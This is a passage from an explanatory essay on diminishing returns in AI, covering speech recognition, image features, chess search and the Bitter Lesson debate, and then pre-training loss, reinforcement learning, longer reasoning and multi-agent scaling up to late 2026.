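| 2000 | Cambridge University, Gaussian mixtures | 19.3% |
| 2004 | IBM, Gaussian mixtures | about 15% |
| 2011 | Microsoft, deep network | 16.1% |
| 2015 | IBM, deep networks | 8.0% |
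| 2017 | IBM, deep networks | 5.5% |

In the table, speech recognition error fell by about a fifth in the four years before 2004. The data therefore support the common account that progress had stalled until deep networks arrived only for the years after 2004. Some of that stall may also be due to reduced effort, because the American defence research agency DARPA ended its main programme on telephone speech in the middle of the decade and fewer teams were competing.

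*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reported results for a deep network trained on only 309 hours of speech and using a single recognition pass. The best older systems used far more data and several passes, so a direct comparison with them understates the network's improvement. A Gaussian system under the same conditions as the network had an error rate of 23.6%. A Gaussian system trained on about 2,000 hours and adapted to each speaker reached 17.1%, so the older method still gained from additional resources, though it's impossible to say how much of the gain came from the data and how much from the adaptation. The deep network did slightly better than this larger system with less than a sixth of the speech.

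Microsoft kept the hidden Markov model and replaced only the bell curves. The network took in several neighbouring slices at once and used the same early layers for every sound, so examples of one sound could improve the recognition of others. The exhausted part was one component of a working system, and engineers could swap it without starting again. (Later systems dropped the hidden states as well, and some dropped phonemes.)

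### Hand-designed image features and AlexNet

Image recognition before 2012 worked in two stages. First, a procedure written by engineers turned small patches of a picture into numbers, for instance by recording the directions in which brightness changed, and summarised those numbers for the whole picture. Then a classifier learned which summaries went with which labels. Only the second stage improved much with more labelled examples. If the first stage discarded the detail that distinguishes two breeds of dog, more labelled pictures could not restore it.

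The classifiers were also hard to scale. Kernel methods, very popular in the 2000s, compare every training example with every other. For the 1.28 million training images in the ImageNet competition, a table of these comparisons would have more than 1.6 trillion entries. Ten times as many images would need a hundred times as many entries, and standard ways of solving the resulting equations could take up to a thousand times as many operations. Leading ImageNet teams avoided this by using linear classifiers, which need computation roughly in proportion to the number of training images. But a linear classifier only weighs the features it is given, so the quality of the hand-designed features mattered even more.

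In the competition, systems had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as wrong if the correct category was not among the system's five guesses.

| Year | Best hand-designed features | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | |
| 2012 | 26.2% | 15.3% |
| 2013 | | 11.7% |
| 2014 | | 6.7% |
| 2015 | | 3.6% |

The network that won in 2012 became known as AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, who built it with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. It had eight layers and about 60 million parameters, and it learned its features from raw pixels. They trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. The winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had first been trained on additional ImageNet pictures. Five networks trained only on the competition's pictures reached an error rate of 16.4%, so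 the additional data explains very little of the lead.

Object detection, in which a system must also find where the object is, provides better evidence of a plateau than two winning entries and a runner-up, which are too few to establish one. In *Do We Need More Training Data or Better Models for Object Detection?*, Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2012) varied both the amount of data and the complexity of detectors built on hand-designed features. The simplest detectors stopped improving at about ten templates per category and a hundred examples per template. Detectors that shared parts between templates did much better with the same features, so the researchers concluded that there was still room for improvement with the existing features.

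AlexNet's successors improved on it through better algorithms as well as more compute. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to published ImageNet results to estimate how much of the improvement came from better algorithms, more compute and more data. From AlexNet to a 2016 network called ResNeXt-101, they attribute 71% of the improvement to algorithms and 29% to compute. From AlexNet to a much larger recent network, they attribute 42% to algorithms, 44% to compute and 15% to data. These estimates depend on the form of the statistical model. They also estimate that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months, with a plausible range of 4 to 25 months.

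### Chess search kept gaining

Chess programs improved for decades with the same core technique. A program tries its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on to a chosen depth. It then scores the final positions and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. A typical position offers about 35 moves, so each extra move of depth, by either side, would multiply the work by about 35. Alpha-beta pruning, which dates from the 1950s, skips lines of play that can't affect the choice. In the best case it lowers that factor to about six, the square root of 35.

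Each extra level of depth therefore multiplies the compute needed by a constant factor, and for a long time each one brought a worthwhile gain in strength. Belle, a machine built at Bell Labs, examined about 160,000 positions a second and earned a master's rating of about 2,250 in 1983. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second in 1997, when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whose rating was about 2,800. If Deep Blue was as strong as Kasparov, a 1,250-fold increase in speed added 550 rating points, or a little over 50 per doubling.

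That figure overstates the hardware's contribution, because Deep Blue also used far more chess knowledge to score positions. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2022 analysis by Tom Adamczewski, who found that hardware had been about twice as important as software in the history of chess programs.

Returns from search in chess diminished, with each additional rating point needing more operations than the last. *Self-Play, Deep Search and Diminishing Returns* (Heinz, 2001) describes matches between programs and versions of themselves that searched deeper, in which each added level helped less than the one before. But search has no fixed window like an n-gram model's. Because chess has exact rules, a program can keep improving by calculating further, limited only by perfect play, and a deeper search corrects some of the mistakes in how it scores positions. Programmers eventually improved the scoring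 too, and in AlphaZero a network learned it from self-play, but search remained central.

### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" and a reply

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a general rule from this history in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing compute have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, he writes, but the gains level off and the built-in knowledge can hold back later progress. He expects search and learning to keep improving as compute grows.

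The image case fits well. Engineers used their knowledge of edges and textures to design good features, but those features then stayed fixed. Rosenfeld's survey fits too. He saw in 2000 that n-gram models were levelling off and suggested adding linguistic knowledge, quoting a call by the speech researcher Fred Jelinek to "put language back into language modeling". But the method that replaced n-gram models contained less explicit grammar than he had hoped for.

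But n-grams are a problem for a simple reading of Sutton. They contained almost no knowledge of language, and Rosenfeld remarked that the text might as well have been a sequence of arbitrary symbols. They learned entirely from data and could use trillions of words, yet they still levelled off. Hidden Markov models are a similar case. Sutton counts them among the winners over knowledge-based speech systems in the 1970s, but deep networks later overtook the Gaussian mixtures that researchers used with them. A method can be general and can use large amounts of data, yet still stop making better predictions when given more.

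The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He points out that networks such as AlexNet owe much to human design. Researchers knew that a cat can appear anywhere in a picture, so they made the layers apply the same small filter across the whole image instead of leaving the network to learn this. People also chose the architecture and labelled the data. Brooks argues that human ingenuity had moved to another part of the work. He also objects to the cost of relying on compute, particularly if chips stop improving at their old rate.

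Brooks is right about AlexNet, and the large share of later progress that Erdil and Besiroglu attribute to algorithms supports him. Their results also support Sutton, because the valuable ideas were mostly ways to use compute more efficiently. They estimate that innovations that let researchers get more from their compute explain between four and eleven times as much of the improvement as innovations that let them get more from their data. Sutton's rule is more useful as advice about which ideas to look for than as a forecast, because it doesn't identify in advance which general method will keep scaling.

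### Telling an exhausted method from a slow one

The best test at the time was to enlarge everything and see whether performance still leveled off at the same point. Williams and colleagues found that a network with 2,048 units stopped benefiting from additional text at four billion words. Adding units lowered perplexity further, but they had no similar remedy for the n-gram model.

Without that test, a method that could still improve could look exhausted. In *Strategies for Training Large Vocabulary Neural Language Models* (2015), a neural model improved very little when its training text grew beyond 500 million tokens. The researchers had allowed every model one week of training, which was too short for the network to make use of the extra text. The time limit didn't hold back the n-gram model, which only has to count the text once. The researchers concluded that the network needed a bigger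 training budget, faster hardware or more machines working in parallel.

Researchers also tested whether anything else could do better than the models with the same information. Rosenfeld describes experiments in which people used common sense and knowledge of the subject to predict or correct text, and they beat the models by a wide margin. So at least some of the remaining error was reducible. Banko and Brill added detail by separating the errors that more text might fix from those it could not.

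Standard measures could also improve without much practical benefit. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (2001) combined techniques that together reduced perplexity by 38% to 50% compared with a basic trigram model, but reduced speech recognition errors by only 8.9%.

Comparing a method with its rival was the hardest check to make in time, because the rate of improvement mattered more than the current score. Neural translation was far worse than phrase-based translation when trained on small amounts of text, but better when trained on large amounts. A laboratory that compared the two only on small amounts would have dropped neural translation. Banko and Brill had warned about this problem in 2001, when the simplest of their programs was among the best with a million words of training text and the worst with a billion.

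Some contemporaries recognised the limits. Rosenfeld described the ceiling on n-gram models more than a decade before neural networks displaced them, and Zhu and colleagues measured a plateau in object detectors in the same year that AlexNet won. Neither expected neural networks to replace these methods. Most computer vision researchers doubted before 2012 that neural networks could compete with the features they designed by hand, and even after AlexNet they debated whether the result would carry over to finding objects within a picture, which it did within about two years.

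Rosenfeld's warning was accurate, but engineers were still getting useful gains from Google's two-trillion-token model seven years later. A forecaster who accepted the warning in 2000 could reasonably have expected trouble for n-grams, but would have had almost no basis for predicting whether they would be replaced in three years or fifteen.

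## Language-model pre-training from GPT-4 to late 2026

In November 2024, news reports suggested that pre-training might be reaching diminishing returns, as n-gram models had. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees doubted it was reliably better at writing code. Days later, Bloomberg reported that new large models at Google and Anthropic had also fallen short of their makers' hopes. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and a model can disappoint its makers even if its loss is as low as a scaling law predicted. The Information also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that Orion matched GPT-4 after only a fifth of its training.

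### Orion becomes GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, put its pre-training compute at about ten times GPT-4's. He found everything a little better, though in ways hard to point to. Some earlier generations had used about a hundred times the compute of the one before, so users should have expected a smaller improvement from GPT-4.5, even if the scaling law held perfectly.

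In the test results OpenAI published at launch, GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time. It scored 71% against 54% on graduate-level science questions, and 37% against 9% on problems from an American school mathematics competition. But o3-mini, a far cheaper model trained to write out its reasoning, scored 80% and 87% on the same tests. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew it from its service for software developers that July.

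GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to a September 2025 analysis by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had found that an extra dollar improved a model more in post-training than in pre-training. Applying the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and preparatory experiments than the competition allowed, so the company applied them to a smaller one. Epoch thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute again.

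Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, gave a different explanation. He told Reuters in November 2024 that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. A year later, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. In 2024 he had called the 2010s the age of scaling, but he now placed most of that decade in an earlier age of research. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models could do.

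Sutskever and Epoch agree that OpenAI moved its effort away from pre-training. They disagree about whether pre-training had stopped working or had only become a worse investment than the alternative. If it had stopped working, putting money back into it should have achieved little.

### Is the text running out?

Sutskever expected an end mainly because data is limited. In a lecture at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he compared internet text to a fossil fuel, since computers keep getting faster but there is only one internet. Under the Chinchilla rule, ten times as much compute requires a little over three times as much text, so a laboratory that keeps multiplying its compute must eventually use up what people have written.

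Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and that developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Meta had just trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens.

At 20 tokens per parameter, this stock of 300 trillion tokens could support at most about 2.7 × 10²⁸ training operations, more than a thousand times Epoch's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The figure comes from the 6ND estimate of training operations, which equals 0.3 × D² when the number of parameters, N, is one-twentieth of the number of tokens, D. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model gained nearly as much from up to four passes over the same text as from fresh text. Four passes would raise the limit sixteenfold. But developers often train smaller models on much more text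 than the 20-token rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run, and at 200 tokens per parameter the limit is ten times lower.

GPT-4.5, at about ten times GPT-4's compute, was well below any of these ceilings, so the total supply of text can't explain its reception. A shortage of particular kinds of text might explain part of it. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pre-training, said in a discussion OpenAI published in April 2025 that compute had been the main constraint up to GPT-4, but that the team was now much more limited by the supply of some kinds of data. A laboratory can run short of good mathematical text, for example, long before it runs short of web pages. The second hundred trillion tokens are also probably worse than the first, because laboratories try to use the best text early.

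The data limit therefore takes effect gradually, making each further increase in compute somewhat less valuable than the formula predicts. This gives laboratories a reason to spend additional money on something else. Better filtering and machine-written text can postpone the limit.

### OpenAI's loss figures

For two years, outsiders argued about this without the most important figure, the pre-training loss, because no leading laboratory published it. OpenAI released its loss figures in November 2026, in the article by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The loss is measured on a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, which OpenAI keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

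Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* recounts that the GPT-4.5 team already relied on the loss on held-out company code, so the company probably did not pick this measure in 2026 to make its latest models look good. Public tests had become less useful to the team because models often saw the questions, or close copies of them, during training.

Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the figures use natural logarithms, so raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the model's perplexity.

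| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began producing new mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

The perplexities are low because much of code is predictable. Once a programmer has opened a bracket or named a variable, the next few tokens are often nearly certain. The remaining uncertainty is concentrated in a minority of tokens, such as the name of the function being called.

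Pachocki prefers to think of a model as a compressor, which is mathematically equivalent to a predictor. A good compressor uses few bits for likely tokens and many for unlikely ones, so the loss gives the average compressed length per token. A million tokens of OpenAI's code would compress to about 164 kilobytes using GPT-4's predictions, and to about 137 kilobytes using those of the model with a loss of 0.76.

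The improvement was uneven. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the chart, thezvi observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). It began to fall with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2, and an unreleased internal model scored lower still. If GPT-5.2's loss was roughly the same as GPT-4's 0.91, the later fall to 0.76 was nearly twice as large as the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

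GPT-4.5 is an exception to the flat stretch, which thezvi attributes to its being a larger model. thezvi places its score near that of GPT-5.5, from 2026. GPT-4.5 therefore apparently predicted code better than the cheaper models OpenAI released before and after it, even though it had seemed to prove that scaling had failed. The extra compute did lower the loss, but buyers questioned whether the improvement justified the price.

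OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation, though AI systems contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Only OpenAI can see its internal records, but its explanation doesn't separate research from compute. The gain would support the old scaling law if most of it came from larger training runs. If most of it came from new methods, the old methods might have been reaching diminishing returns while better ones replaced them.

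### Dates are not operations

Raschka takes the series as confirmation that pre-training never plateaued. In his account, it had just become boring, and attention had moved to reinforcement learning. But he would still like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which is the most important information missing from it. OpenAI plotted its models by date, so a flat line over three years could mean either that a hundred times more compute produced no improvement or that OpenAI used no more compute than before.

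The gap is harder to fill because the irreducible loss is unknown. Suppose the loss on this code falls with compute at the corrected Chinchilla rate, an exponent of 0.178. That rate comes from web text, so the result is only illustrative. If the irreducible loss is 0.30, going from 0.91 to 0.76 is equivalent to about a fivefold increase in compute. The increase is about 13-fold if the irreducible loss is 0.50, and about 125-fold if it is 0.65. A company could easily manage a fivefold increase between 2023 and 2026, but a 125-fold increase would need better methods as well as bigger runs.

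Microsoft's result gives outsiders one data point for which they can estimate the compute. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, reported a loss of 0.819 for its base model and said this was in the same range as the loss of the base model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The losses are comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test text, with permission, and the same tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), Microsoft's model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active at a time, and trained for 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 processors.

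That is 14.6 million processor-hours. At the chips' rated speed and ordinary efficiency, this is between 3 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, depending on the numerical precision. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. Microsoft therefore seems to have reached a loss well below GPT-4's with perhaps two to five times the compute. At the corrected Chinchilla rate, five times the compute would remove only a quarter of the reducible loss, so better methods, or training text with more code, probably explains much of the improvement.

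Microsoft similarly claims that the model's pre-training was 4 to 12 times more efficient, in operations, than that of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a Chinese competitor, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*. The wide range suggests that the figure depends on which test is used to match the models. The result is not fully independent of OpenAI's, because Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032.

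### Could the shape be an artefact?

According to thezvi, Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it; thezvi doubts this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Several features of the measurement could distort the curve, though not all in the same direction.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, roughly doubling the number of distinct tokens. A larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.91 per token on a file of 1,000 tokens, for a total loss of 910. If the new tokenizer splits the file into 950 tokens, the same total loss averages 0.96 per token, although the model predicts the file equally well. If OpenAI did not correct for this change, the models improved more than the flat stretch suggests.

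A uniform correction would not remove the fall in 2026 if the models from GPT-5.2 onwards share a tokenizer, but the fall would look less abrupt because some of the improvement would move back into the flat years. Suleyman suggests that laboratories report bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the original text in bytes, so the choice of tokenizer doesn't matter.

The test set is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, but this matters less for large differences than for small ones. Every model is tested on the same snapshot, so an unusually difficult file raises all the scores together, and chance is unlikely to produce a gap of 0.15. Chance could more easily explain the minor ups and downs among the models before GPT-5.3.

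A more serious worry is that all the text is code from one company. Pachocki himself warns that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on. Recent models could have a weaker form of the same problem. Laboratories competed to sell programming assistants in 2025 and 2026, and a company that added more code to its training text would lower its model's loss on code without necessarily improving the model at anything else. Raschka lists the share of code in the training mix among the dull details that may bring future gains. Older models might also do badly on a recent snapshot simply because they finished training before some of the programming tools in it existed.

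The chart also dates each model by its release or evaluation. If OpenAI used release dates for its public models and an evaluation date for its internal one, the last points are too close together and the final drop looks steeper than it was.

None of these explanations easily accounts for the whole fall, particularly since Microsoft reached a similar loss with its own model. Together, though, they make its apparent timing unreliable. Pre-training at OpenAI may have improved slowly through 2024 and 2025 and then faster, without the clean break that appears in the chart.

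Critics also question what the score shows about a model's ability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the sudden mathematical results but doesn't accept that the lower loss must have caused them, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. These objections limit what the series can establish about intelligence, but they have less bearing on whether pre-training still lowers the loss.

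### Figures from other laboratories

Microsoft was the only other company to answer with a figure. thezvi called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs, and noted that legal restrictions following a stock-market listing might prevent Anthropic from doing so before 14 December. Even if each company only compared its own models with one another, the results would be enough to show whether the flat years were common to the industry.

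The evidence from elsewhere is weaker, but it suggests that they were not. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a technical lead on the project, wrote that improvements in pre-training had contributed to a jump as big as any the team had seen, and that there were no walls in sight. He gave no loss figures. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the transcript of a June speech, states that "the scaling laws are holding" and forecasts a thousandfold increase in compute over the next few years. Both companies were promoting products. The speech also describes progress as "log linear", meaning that multiplying compute by a given factor adds about the same amount of ability each time, so even on this optimistic account, returns per operation diminish steeply.

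### A limit or a shift of investment?

The record clearly supports diminishing returns in the ordinary power-law sense. GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 and was a little better at most things. Returns also diminished commercially, since by early 2025 a dollar spent on post-training improved a model more than a dollar spent on making it larger. Neither is evidence that loss was higher than the scaling curve predicted. To establish that, OpenAI would have to publish the compute behind each point on the curve and a scaling law fitted beforehand to smaller runs.

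The flat years remain odd, because methods were supposedly improving throughout. If efficiency tripled each year, which is Ord's figure, training GPT-5.2 with the same compute as GPT-4 would have been equivalent to using about twenty times as much compute with GPT-4's methods. At the corrected Chinchilla rate, that should have removed about 40% of the reducible loss.

OpenAI may have used better methods to make its models cheaper to run instead of better at prediction. Its prices fit this explanation. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens when it was released, and GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 and $14. Cheaper chips and thinner margins could account for part of the drop. Lowering the cost of running a model at the same loss is also progress, but the chart can't show it.

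OpenAI may also have tried to improve and failed. SemiAnalysis, an outside research firm, claimed in November 2025 that the company had not completed a full-scale pre-training run for a widely released new model since GPT-4o, in May 2024. If so, several points on the flat line may be versions of much the same base model, measured again after different post-training. They would then be weak evidence of what a new, larger run could have achieved. The claim is consistent with GPT-4.5 only if a short-lived research preview doesn't count as a wide release.

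A hard limit fits the evidence worst of all the explanations. If pre-training had reached its limit with GPT-4, GPT-4.5 should not have scored lower than the models around it, and renewed investment should not have brought the loss down to 0.76. The scarcity of good data probably helped make pre-training a poor investment in 2024 and 2025, so Sutskever's account is partly right. But he and Epoch predicted opposite results for when laboratories returned to pre-training, and the results of 2026 favour Epoch's prediction.

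The hardest question to settle is how much of the recovery came from the old research direction. If new methods produced most of it, Sutskever could fairly reply that research had ended the plateau, as he said it would have to. But the models in the series still learn by predicting the next token, and engineers have been making that process more efficient since before GPT-4. In that sense, the recovery came from the same research direction, which was not exhausted.

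## Returns from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and many agents

OpenAI's models became much better at mathematics and programming in years when their pre-training loss hardly changed. The company was using reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length, then letting them use more tokens on each problem. By 2026 it was also running thousands of copies of a model on a single task. Each of these three uses of compute has its own steep returns curve.

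### Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. One plotted the score against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute the finished model used to answer. Each horizontal axis was logarithmic and covered a hundredfold range.

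In October 2025, Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compared the gains from using more compute for answering with the gains from using more for reinforcement learning. A hundredfold increase in answering compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to about 66%. That is about half the gain, so going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take about twice as many tenfold increases, or 10,000 times as much compute.

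Ord checked this against a chart from the launch of o3, o1's successor. The chart covers three tenfold increases in reinforcement learning for o1 and a fourth for o3, over which the score on another version of the test rises from about 26% to 88%. If the exchange rate is right, o3's extra tenfold increase should raise the score about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens. OpenAI's charts do show o3 matching o1 with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3, but Ord had to assume that GPT-5 received another tenfold increase, so that comparison adds little evidence.

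His last step brings in pre-training. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, had suggested that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more compute at the time of use. If P, T and R are the multiples of pre-training, answering compute and reinforcement learning that produce the same gain, then:

T = P^1.5 and R = T² = P³

If P is 100, the usual step between GPT generations up to GPT-4, then T is 1,000 and R is 1,000,000, so a gain of that size would take a million times more reinforcement learning. Because R is the square of T, any error in T is magnified. If the earlier studies should have found a T of 300 instead of 1,000, R would be 90,000.

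Ord links the poor returns to how little the model learns from each attempt. In pre-training it gets a correction at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and then receive a single reward. He estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training.

### Cheap only at the start

Reinforcement learning was still an excellent investment at first, because laboratories had spent almost nothing on it. In Ord's illustration, reinforcement learning adds 1% to the cost of pre-training for o1 and 10% for o3. This tenfold increase raises the total training cost by only about 9%, and it lets the company get the same answers with a third of the tokens.

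Scaling up reinforcement learning stops being cheap once it costs as much as pre-training, a point that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appeared to have reached with Grok 4 in July 2025. From there, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Ord estimated in November 2025 that laboratories had scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. A second millionfold increase would multiply that cost by about a million. He thought a further 10-fold or 100-fold increase might bring another jump or two in reasoning, after which cheap scaling would be over.

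His exchange rates also suggest when a laboratory should return to pre-training. If it spends equally on reinforcement learning and pre-training, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would be worth about a 2.2-fold increase in pre-training, but the same money would pay for a tenfold increase in pre-training. If the two gains add up, the best split puts a quarter of training compute into reinforcement learning and the rest into pre-training. The fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss in 2026 fits this reasoning, though the company may have had other reasons to return to pre-training.

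### How far to trust the million

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls Ord's framing useful but objects that the data on reinforcement learning are limited, since the training curves all come from one company and one competition. Percentage scores also flatten near the top and bottom, so a slope measured between 33% and 66% may not hold elsewhere.

The exchange rate doesn't apply to the early stage of reinforcement learning either. A model that has only been pre-trained gains much less from a hundred times more tokens, because it hasn't learned to use them. Ord accepts this, and says the most important effect of the early training was to let models benefit from reasoning about 30 times longer.

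A more hopeful objection is that the rate of improvement is specific to one way of training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that different training recipes level off at different ceilings. Part of the shallow slope may also come from models writing longer answers as training proceeds. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. That alone would halve the slope on a logarithmic chart. In that case, a method that kept answers short would recover much of the loss.

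Leading laboratories mostly keep these training curves confidential, so outsiders have no good way to repeat Ord's measurement on the models of 2026. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), a February exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, he predicted appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards, so continued progress in 2026 doesn't refute him. He expected larger pre-training runs to bring some further gains in the meantime. He also pointed out that reinforcement learning mainly improves abilities that a computer can check, so even good returns there might not carry over to other work.

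### Longer reasoning and its price

The o1 chart gives a simple rule for longer reasoning. Between about 20% and 80%, the score follows:

score = 20 + 30 × log₁₀(k)

Here k is the compute the model uses divided by the compute it needed to score 20%. Every tenfold increase in compute adds 30 percentage points to the score, and every doubling adds about nine.

| Compute per answer | Score | Extra compute for one more point |
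|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 80% | 8 |

Ord found much the same slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. But for some combinations of model and test, scores level off before 80%, and for others the slope is worse throughout.

One would expect a logarithmic curve if the problems in a test differ enormously in how much reasoning they need. Suppose a third of them need up to 1,000 tokens, another third up to 10,000, and the rest up to 100,000. Each tenfold increase in the token limit then lets the model solve another third. After the model has solved every problem that longer reasoning can solve, raising the limit further doesn't improve its score.

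Longer reasoning also adds to the cost of every answer, whereas a laboratory pays for training only once. The first reasoning models cost perhaps 1% more to train than the models they were built on, but using them at full strength could cost 30 times as much per answer. Ord considers this a lasting burden because leading developers already spend more on running models than on training them.

However, the price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, combined price records with test results to estimate the cost of reaching a given score. Much of the progress on advanced tests had come from using more expensive models, but the price of matching an earlier score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The team also looked only at openly available models,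 to limit the effect of shrinking profit margins, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. That left about a threefold improvement each year, which they attributed to better algorithms.

At the slope in the table, a user with a fixed budget that buys 5 to 10 times more reasoning each year would gain 21 to 30 points a year. This estimate is rough because part of the fall in price comes from models that need fewer tokens. Developers achieve this partly by collecting successful long answers and training a later model on them.

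Epoch AI makes the same general point against Ord, that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. Both can be right, because Epoch AI is describing the cost of matching an ability that models already have, and Ord the cost of reaching a new one. Someone who found o1's mathematics too expensive in 2024 only had to wait for the price to fall. A laboratory attempting a problem that no model has solved has no earlier success to make cheaper, so it has to pay for the next hundredfold increase at the current price.

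### Many agents at once

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. A laboratory can run many agents in parallel and let them exchange messages. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an 88-hour run of about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

The futurist Ramez Naam argued in an October 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion that such numbers are weak evidence of what the additional agents contributed. In his view, running more agents solves many problems faster, but gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop. He was replying to models of AI research in which adding researchers yields far larger gains. In one, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers. In another, by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling research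 labour multiplies the rate of software improvement by about 2.6. The argument matters to Naam because he had already concluded, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that AI's contribution to its own improvement is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself.

Naam ranks returns by how quickly they fall. He puts logarithmic returns below a power law because each tenfold increase in the input adds only a fixed amount. The lowest group contains cases in which each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. He places the clearest evidence on large teams in these last two groups, though he wishes there were more of it.

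Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* recounts results from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document Anthropic published with the model. Most of the improvement from adding agents came from going from one to ten. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when given more time.

Probability explains part of the flattening. If each agent has an independent 1% chance of solving a problem, and someone can recognise a correct answer, ten agents succeed about 10% of the time and 100 agents about 63%. With 1,000 agents success is nearly certain, and the next 9,000 add almost nothing. Copies of one model also tend to miss the same ideas, and if none of them can find the idea a problem requires, adding more copies leaves the chance of success at zero.

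Letting AI agents talk to one another doesn't reliably improve their results. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* describes 180 experiments in which single agents and small teams had the same token budget. Teams with a central coordinator did 81% better than single agents on financial analysis, where separate agents could study sales, costs and markets at the same time.

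On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every team of agents did between 39% and 70% worse than a single agent, because each action changed the materials available for the next. Once one agent could do about 45% of a task, adding others helped little or hurt performance.

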